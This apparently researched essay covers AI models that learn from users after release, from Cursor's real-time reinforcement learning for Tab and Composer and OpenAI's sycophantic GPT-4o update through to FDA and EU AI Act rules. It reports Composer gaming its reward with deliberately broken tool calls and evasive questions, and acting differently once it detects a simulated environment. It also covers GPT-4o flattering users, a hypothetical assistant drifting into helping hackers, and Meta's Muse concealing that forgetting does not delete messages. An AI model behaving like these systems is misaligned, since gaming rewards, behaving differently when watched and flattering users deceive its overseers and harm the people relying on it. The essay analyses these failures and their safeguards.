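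One way to hold back bad suggestions is to filter them. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change Tab itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

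0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only when it is at least that likely to be accepted. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and jumps to other places in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that programmers didn't want. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would show 79 for the same work, and programmers would again accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70.

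### Why the data should come from the current checkpoint

Tab learns by a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model produces output a when the code is s, and R the reward. The gradient of the expected reward J is:

∇J = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

The average, E, is over outputs that the current model produces. Data from an older checkpoint can push the weights the wrong way.

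For example, suppose Tab can complete a line in two ways. Programmers accept completion A half the time and completion B three-quarters of the time, so their average rewards are 0.25 and 0.5. The old checkpoint chose A 90% of the time, and the current one chooses each equally often. In 100 fresh suggestions, the total reward is 12.5 for A and 25 for B, so training favours B, the better completion. In 100 suggestions from the old checkpoint, the totals are 22.5 for A and 5 for B, so training the current model on them would favour A. The old data was suitable for the old checkpoint because the formula makes a larger update for a rare output, and B was rare then.

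To get fresh data after each update, Cursor has to show the new model to users. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Jain contrasts this with most other language model developers, who train on fixed datasets or labels from paid workers and release a new model every few months.

### The five-hour cycle

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. It searches a project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a task. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor had extended the method to Composer.

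Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' responses into rewards. Cursor has not published the reward formula, but Federico Cassano, its research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about what the model produced. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights, and Cursor tests the new checkpoint. If the tests show no significant loss of ability, Cursor deploys the checkpoint behind Auto, a setting that chooses a model for the user. The process takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model being trained.

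One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public benchmarks. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the median task description is only 390 characters long.

A test for "significant" losses can still miss a slow decline. If every update lowered some ability by 0.1 percentage points, nobody would notice the change from one checkpoint to the next, but the losses would add up to about 14 points over a month of five-hour cycles. Comparing each checkpoint with a much older one would catch this. Jackson and colleagues mention only the risk that a checkpoint is worse than the previous one.

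### What the A/B test shows

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product. The model was Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These figures are the company's own. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users took part, how long the test ran or how uncertain the results are. The first two measures are probably close to what the reward measures, so they show that the model learned what Cursor trained it to do, but not necessarily that the code got better.

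A model could improve its figures by attempting fewer requests. Suppose 80 of every 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and 90% of the model's edits persist for easy requests but only 40% for hard ones. Overall, 80% of its edits persist. If it stopped making edits for hard requests, the figure would rise to 90%, but users would get less done. To rule this out, Cursor would have to publish the share of requests for which each version made an edit.

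There seems to be no independent test of the live training. The firm Artificial Analysis has tested a later model, Composer 2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports the results. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding benchmarks, close to GPT-5.5's 65 and Claude Opus 4.7's 67, and in its fast mode it cost about a tenth as much per task as Opus. The scores confirm that Composer is capable, but most of its training took place before release, so they don't measure what the live training added. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which announces a larger model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, also gives no new figures for the live training.

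### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer twice learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began producing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which the company describes as deliberate.

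The reward alone can explain this behaviour. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, and success earns 1 and failure −1. The average reward is −0.6, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Broken calls were left out of the training data, so training did not discourage them, and their share of the outputs grew. Cursor's engineers fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

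The second case was harder to spot because Composer should ask a question when a request is ambiguous. However, part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward never discouraged asking too many questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. The engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and rewrote the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

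Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier in live training but also harder to get away with, since real users are trying to get something done. That is true of failures users can see, such as a pointless question, which will probably annoy a programmer. But a programmer may be satisfied with code that has a hidden security flaw, and the flaw then earns a reward. Both of Cursor's repairs came from outside the training and required people to recognise that a rising score did not mean better work.

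Training before release needs similar supervision. In simulated sessions, Composer 2 started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used no tool except the command line. The engineers added rewards to discourage such behaviour. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents monitoring Composer 2.5's training helped them find some reward hacking.

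### What makes the loop workable

Most Composer sessions are short, so users respond to a code edit within an hour, soon enough for the next retraining cycle to use their feedback. A five-hour cycle would be useless if the only reliable signal were whether the software still worked a year later.

Cursor also has a lot of feedback, which it needs because each response is a noisy signal. Distinguishing a 30% acceptance rate from a 30.5% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 67,000 suggestions from each version. Tab handles about 17 million requests an hour. A company with a thousand users could use the same method but would have to wait much longer for each update.

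The task is also narrow. Cassano says Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own editor. Keeping an edit means roughly the same thing for most programmers, and one set of tests can cover much of the work. User approval is a poorer guide for a general assistant, which may be asked for medical advice or an opinion on someone's poem.

A single company controls both the product and the training, so it can see that a programmer deleted the model's code and can also change the model's weights. A company that makes only an editor can't change the weights of a model it rents, and a company that only sells access to a model doesn't see the deletion. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since brought the product and model teams together. The editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also make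 both models and coding tools.

Finally, the model must be good before live training starts. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, and without users there is no feedback. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Before release, Cursor trained the model further, using both pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, and admitted using it after users found out. It said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model.

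Simulation is the more efficient way to teach basic skills. A simulated task can be attempted 16 or 128 times from the same prompt, so GRPO or a similar method can compare the attempts, whereas a real user's request gives only one. A failed simulation uses only computing time, but a failure in live use also wastes a user's time. Cassano adds that waiting for fresh user data leaves chips idle for long periods. Live training is the "cherry on top," according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure for Composer.

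But simulation has weaknesses that live training avoids. A programmer is harder to imitate than a programmer's computer, and Cassano says the model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and use tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that in June 2026 Cursor was training a model from scratch on SpaceX's computers. Having its own base model removes Cursor's dependence on Moonshot, but the long initial training run is still necessary, and Cursor now has to do it itself.

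### Recommendation systems did it earlier

Systems that choose videos or advertisements were learning from live use before Composer existed. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes one built by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Standard software separates training from serving, so a model cannot respond to customers' feedback in real time. ByteDance joined the two and accepted some loss of reliability so that the model could learn faster. The company uses the system in a recommendation product that it sells to other businesses.

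Recommendation suits frequent retraining even better than coding does. Whether someone watches a video is known within minutes, and a bad recommendation usually does little harm. The model's structure also helps, because it stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user or video. Some systems save memory by letting unrelated items share an embedding, but Monolith gives each item its own and deletes those that have expired. Learning about one video therefore mostly doesn't affect what the model has learned about others. Composer has no such separation, so each update can change any of its weights and risks making it forget what it learned earlier.

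### What runs by itself and what engineers do

Cursor's cycle automates the routine work of retraining, but engineers design and maintain every part of it:

| Step | What the software does | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Records users' responses to the current checkpoint | Decide which responses to record |
| Scoring | Converts responses into rewards | Write the reward and repair it when the model exploits it |
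| Updating | Calculates new values for the weights | Choose the algorithm and its settings |
| Testing | Runs the new checkpoint on the test suites | Write the tests and replace outdated ones |
| Deploying | Delivers the new weights to users | Set the standard for release |

Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each checkpoint. Even if nobody does, the tests need regular maintenance. Tasks in the third version of CursorBench involve more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first, because programmers now give agents bigger jobs. Keeping the tests secret is also difficult. Cursor later disclosed that an old copy of its code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

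The cycle may have to slow down as Composer improves. Agents that work alone for hours get feedback less often, although each response covers a finished job instead of a single edit. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle for this reason, after first shortening it to make training more stable. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each would need its own tests and would get noisier feedback because it would learn from fewer users.

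## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and why assistants are frozen between releases

Like Cursor, OpenAI has trained a deployed model on users' reactions. For its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, it added a reward based on users' ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

### What changed in training

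OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such an update. Engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model.

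The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery.

Changes that each look harmless can have this effect together. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.62. At 45%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.665. If three changes each shifted 15% of the total towards ratings, each would pass a separate test and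 any two would be safe together, but all three together would train the model to flatter. OpenAI has not published the real proportions.

### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the new model, OpenAI ran its standard tests on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and the results were good. Its safety tests were mostly for harm by malicious users. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to it, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

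None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. A few testers' impressions conflicted with good quantitative results, and the company relied on the quantitative results.

The A/B test was a weak check because, like the new reward, it measured users' approval rather than the quality of the answers. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on such a test even if its answers have got worse.

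OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become fawning. OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many of them asked it for personal advice.

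Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticised that account as "relatively thin", but compared the second, longer one to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the second account, OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would announce even subtle updates.

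OpenAI also wanted to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is harder. A user who quits her job on ChatGPT's advice may need six months to find out whether the advice was good. At the rate of five major updates in GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI would have released two more by then. Collecting a million ratings would nearly eliminate random noise, but if people prefer to hear that they are right, the average would still favour flattery.

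### A test result applies to one version

GPT-4o's weights were frozen throughout the episode, so OpenAI could switch everyone back to a version it had already tested. If OpenAI had retrained the model every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, it would have trained about ten more checkpoints on users' reactions to flattering responses during the two days it spent monitoring the release.

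Safety tests also depend on frozen weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that keeps learning after it passes its tests. When CodeBot refuses to help with hacking, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to give in to these objections and gradually refuses less. User feedback would never correct this, because criminals who get help are as satisfied as anyone else, and their victims can't rate the conversation.

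A developer could retest the model after every update, as Cursor does, but automatic tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and a five-hour cycle would leave experts little time to test seriously whether the model will help with biological weapons. If the model also learned from the test conversations, it might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

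The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it needs retesting. But it is hard to decide how to measure drift. Distance in weight space is a poor guide, since GPT-6 Astra's tiny edit greatly changed a small model's maths score, while evolution strategies can move weights a long way with much less effect. Another suggestion is to identify the mechanisms inside the model that make it refuse harmful requests, and check after each update that they still work. That would be quicker than testing thousands of prompts, but researchers don't yet have reliable tools for tracking such mechanisms while a model learns.

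### One set of weights for many users

Giving each user a personal model would also be expensive because the chip would spend most of its time loading weights, as it does with the separately perturbed models in evolution strategies. When users share the same weights, the chip can read them once and produce a token for each user in the batch.

Take a model with 27 billion weights, which needs 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A chip that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second takes 18 milliseconds to read it, and in that time could produce a token for each of 50 users. With 50 personal copies, it would have to read 2,700 gigabytes, which takes 0.9 seconds, and no single chip has room for that much. (This ignores the memory and calculation that each conversation needs anyway.)

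Adapters, the small sets of extra weights that LoRA adds to a shared model, take up much less memory than full copies. One with 0.1% as many weights as the 27-billion-weight model needs only 54 megabytes, so 50 of them would raise the reading time from 18 milliseconds to 18.9. Adapters for 500 million users would take up 27 petabytes, a thousandth of what full copies would need.

Google already lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA. Transformer compares a LoRA adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Newer designs for continual learning need more than an adapter. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the prospects for such methods, points out that almost all the weights in Google's Hope can change during a session.

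The serving cost is an argument against personal weights, but not against learning from users in general. Composer's users all get the same new weights, which avoids the cost.

### Tay and hostile teachers

A different problem with shared weights is that anything one group of users teaches the model affects everyone else. The usual warning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went* reports that Tay imitated a young American woman and that its website said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

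Some of Tay's offensive output involved no learning. Tweeting "repeat after me" at Tay made it repeat whatever followed, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016). A bot with frozen weights could have the same flaw. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay later produced offensive remarks of its own, and Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *TayTweets with Trolls* says that it used people's replies to refine its conversational model. These accounts don't establish how much of the abuse came from repetition and how much from learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and Peter Lee, who ran its research division, admitted a "critical oversight". The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not this one.

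A model could also absorb private information. If a doctor pasted a patient's record into a chat and the record was trained into the shared weights, a stranger might later get it out by asking the right question. The developer could delete a stored copy of the record, but Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that nobody has a reliable way to remove one fact from a model's weights without damaging the rest.

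Giving each user personal weights would limit both kinds of damage, since a troll would corrupt only his own copy and the patient's record would stay in the doctor's copy. But personal weights cost more to run and are harder to test than shared ones, so the developer has to weigh these drawbacks against the risk of users affecting one another.

### Memory outside the weights

Developers avoid most of these problems by storing what an assistant learns as text and putting the relevant parts into its prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the user's question. The assistant can then give a museum's new opening hours as soon as the museum posts them on its website.

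Memory features similarly summarise what a user has said in past conversations and add the summary to later chats. Coding agents read their notes about a project at the start of each session. Skills are folders of instructions and other resources for particular jobs, such as preparing a company's invoices. An agent opens a skill only when it needs it.

A system of this kind can adapt quickly without changing any weights. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* reports that Meta's assistant, Muse, updates a profile of each user every hour from chats, messages and emails, and analyses the day's conversations every night. It can infer goals the user never mentioned. In one internal example, it noted that short nudges might work better after 10 pm. Muse can also share lessons with Meta about which nudges persuade people, after removing identifying details.

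Users can read Muse's files, but asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily delete the original message. Muse is instructed not to draw attention to this.

Stored text also has technical limits. A search can miss the right note, and a summary can leave out a detail that later matters. Prompts have limited length, so an agent that works for days has to keep compressing its history.

### When notes are enough

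*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests when such notes are enough and when the weights have to change. Researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, changed only the prompt. GEPA uses evolutionary search to rewrite the instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds and removes entries in a playbook of advice. Other methods, including GRPO and self-distillation, changed the weights. Self-distillation trains the model on new material while pulling it towards the answers it gave before.

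| What changed | Changing the prompt | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects, one after another | GEPA learned finance quickly, then lost nearly all of the gain while learning biology | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts that Wikipedia editors revised between November 2025 and February 2026 | GEPA learned the most new facts but got worse on unchanged ones | GRPO made smaller gains without this loss; self-distillation damaged unchanged facts |
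| Company reports from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | GEPA and ACE did badly on later years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years; GRPO got worse |
| Three-step tasks in Gmail | ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5% | Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model from 0% to 40.0% |

The Gmail result suggests notes work well when a model already has the basic skills. One task was to create a label, rename it and apply it to an email. The larger model could often do this without help, and the playbook added advice from earlier attempts. The smaller model could not complete any three-step task until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger agent's successes. Because the two methods used different models, the figures don't show which would work better on the same model.

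No method of updating the weights was best in every case. Self-distillation protected old skills when the subject changed, but when facts changed, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO did better on revised facts, where each answer was clearly right or wrong. It did badly on share prices, where a sound judgement can earn a bad reward because the market moved for some other reason. Training an assistant on users' reactions could have the same problem, because those reactions are also a poor guide to whether an answer was good.

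The 62% result on share prices also calls for some caution, because in a year when most shares rise, a model can beat 50% just by predicting "up" more often.

The researchers conclude that changing the prompt is not enough in most of these settings. But their tests put prompting at a disadvantage in two ways. GEPA rewrote a single prompt when it moved from finance to biology, whereas a developer could store a separate skill for each subject and lose nothing. They also didn't test retrieval, which is the obvious way to handle a revised Wikipedia article. Even GEPA scored only 0.24 on the changed facts, so an assistant that could look them up would probably have beaten all eight methods.

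### How close is learning in the weights?

As of late November 2026, no major developer has announced a general assistant whose weights change while people talk to it. OpenAI and Anthropic still release numbered versions. The blogger thezvi mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and their model card in *AI #196*. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

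xAI's Grok may come closest. In February 2026, Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2 based on use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. Aigazine's *Grok 4.20 posts 12.11% returns in Alpha Arena trading competition* says that each version goes through A/B tests before release. If these accounts are right, Grok was still frozen between releases, only for shorter periods. Neither source is strong, and they leave open how much of each weekly improvement came from new weights.

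Developers who build on these models switch versions quickly. Vercel, which routes requests to many companies' models, estimates that a model's use has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). Frozen weights are less of a handicap when a replacement arrives so soon.

Some researchers expected more progress by now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues, largely from Google's research, that such a solution may be close. In Titans, one of Google's designs, a small memory network changes its own weights when the input is surprising. In a test of Google's later system, Hope, models had to learn Manchu and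 then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their input. An ordinary model lost the first language when it was given the second, while a version with three of Hope's memory blocks kept almost all of it.

Google has since further developed the sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues, which moves recent learning into new parameters. In October 2026, two of these researchers reported that a model learned a series of new languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. But Search Engine Journal notes that the experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, that the new facts came from documents rather than users' conversations, and that nobody outside the team has replicated the results. Google hasn't said what a sleep cycle costs or whether any product will use one.

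Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's earlier Nested Learning work was not a breakthrough and probably just made models "forget a little bit less". He thinks a system that learns as people do would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve, both of which researchers do in today's experiments.

Personal learning may arrive sooner on small models. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes training an agent with 4 billion weights through conversation, until its first reply suited the user in three sessions in a row. At two bytes per weight, such a model needs 8 gigabytes, so many people could keep a copy on their own computer and avoid the cost of serving personal weights from a data centre. But one of the simulated users was a student who wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, so an agent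 that learned to please this student would also learn to deceive a teacher.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that companies may be the first large customers for this kind of learning. An employer could pay for a model that trains regularly on its code and internal documents. A 54-gigabyte copy shared by 10,000 employees comes to 5.4 megabytes per employee, a tenth of the size of the personal adapter. The employer could also control who teaches the model and test each version before staff use it, but one department's confidential documents could still end up in answers given to another department.

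## What the law asks of software that keeps learning after release

A company that sells software for diagnosing patients may need a regulator's permission for a single change to the algorithm, although an employer usually doesn't need permission to retrain a coding assistant on its own documents. Medical software is a useful example of how the law treats learning after release, because US regulators have worked since 2019 on a way to approve an algorithm's future changes in advance.

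### Why a change can need a new review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, which can be software. A high-risk device needs full approval, based on evidence that it is safe and effective. Many others need only "510(k) clearance," for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with lower risks.

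On each FDA review route, a company submits evidence about one version of its device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the system evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same. This works for a hip implant, but if a company retrains the model in its diagnostic software, the test results it gave FDA apply to the old version, not the one it now sells.

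The maker therefore has to apply again before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to what the device is for. The rule is stricter for devices with full approval, which generally need a new application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its model four times a year might have to apply each time.

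In 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with the device, and FDA reviews both together. The maker can then release any change that follows the plan without another application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts, and the current edition, issued in August 2025, recommends the same three. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another way to meet the law.

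### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's examples is software for intensive care. It reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms.

The plan first describes the modifications. For this device, retraining may lower the false-alarm rate, but sensitivity (the share of real episodes the software detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original version's. FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the maker can test individually. The description also states how often updates will happen, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

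The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and promises not to release a version that fails.

FDA's example leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original software is known to detect exactly 95% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points, so the maker has to show that the new version detects at least 93%. In testing, it detects 94%. With 5,000 real episodes in the test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.3% to 94.7%, and the new version passes. With only 500, the interval runs from about 91.9% to 96.1%, and the new version fails because the interval extends below 93%. Even a small update can therefore need thousands of confirmed cases.

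The margin applies to the original device, and FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. These comparisons would catch the kind of slow decline that Cursor's checks on Composer could miss.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, first separately and then together. Fewer false alarms would help nurses take alarms seriously, but a missed episode could kill someone. Retraining could also help most patients while making the software worse for a group that is rare in the new data. If the maker also planned to support a second brand of monitor, it would have to consider whether retraining on data from the first brand would harm performance on the second.

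In FDA's example, the maker later finds that a retrained model can predict instability before it begins. This is a more useful device, but the maker needs a new application to market it that way, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The guidance gives similar examples for other devices:

| Planned change | What the maker does later | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Run skin-lesion software on more phones and tablets | Adds two phones that meet the plan's camera specification and pass its tests | No |
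| Run skin-lesion software on more phones and tablets | Adds a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Run skin-lesion software on more phones and tablets | Offers a version directly to patients | Yes |
| Retrain ventilator software for patients with a particular condition | Retrains it, but uses a different reference standard from the one in the plan | Yes |
| Detect more misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retrains the model and reaches the target | No |
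| Detect more misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Adds detection of collapsed lungs | Yes |

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. The FDA can then have it seized or seek an injunction.

### Few plans, and mostly locked devices

Fibresolve helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's maker retrained it under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out, and to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The plan let the maker replace one locked version, meaning one that doesn't learn while in use, with another.

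Such plans are rare. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). About 72% of the plans reported all three parts and a way of notifying users.

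Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect unidentified barriers. But a maker that doesn't intend to retrain its model doesn't need a plan, so the figure doesn't show how many makers wanted one and gave up.

It is unclear whether any authorised device learns continuously in use. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were locked. *AEGIS*, a more recent paper on monitoring medical AI, describes them as "generally locked" and counts more than 1,500 authorised devices as of June 2026.

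US law doesn't forbid software that keeps learning after release. The FDA's guidance explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically, including continuous ones, and the agency suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning."

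Frequent updates also make testing harder. Updating the intensive-care software every five hours, as often as Cursor has updated Composer, would produce 144 versions in 30 days. If all of them were slightly below the required sensitivity and the test wrongly passed 2.5% of such versions, three or four would reach patients. A stricter test would need more confirmed cases. The maker would also have to keep finding new cases, because choosing versions by their scores on the same cases gradually fits the software to those cases.

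Devices built on generative AI are even harder to cover with a plan, because they may depend on another company's model. FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate such devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering an evaluation like the one doctors go through, and may accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this monitoring might have to include the underlying model as well as the device. For now these are only ideas for discussion and change no rules.

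### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which applies well beyond medicine, has a similar exception for planned changes. Its "high-risk" systems include AI that sorts job applications or assesses credit, and medical software that needs an outside assessment under device law. The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must put it through a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the Act's requirements.

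Article 43 requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification." Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

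The Act gives much less detail than FDA's guidance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define future changes. The Act's concept of a "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, so a maker may have to judge the same update by two standards.

Article 15 addresses a risk specific to systems that continue to learn after release, that their outputs can distort the data they later learn from. Suppose the intensive-care software sounds an alarm, a nurse treats the patient, and the patient never becomes unstable. If the software recorded this as a false alarm, it would learn to stay silent for similar patients. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops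 with suitable measures. Here, the developer could exclude treated patients from the training data or have doctors judge whether each alarm was justified.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. For uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

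### Who answers for a modified general-purpose model

Separate rules have applied to new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. A provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If it keeps training the model after release, it remains the provider and must keep the documentation up to date.

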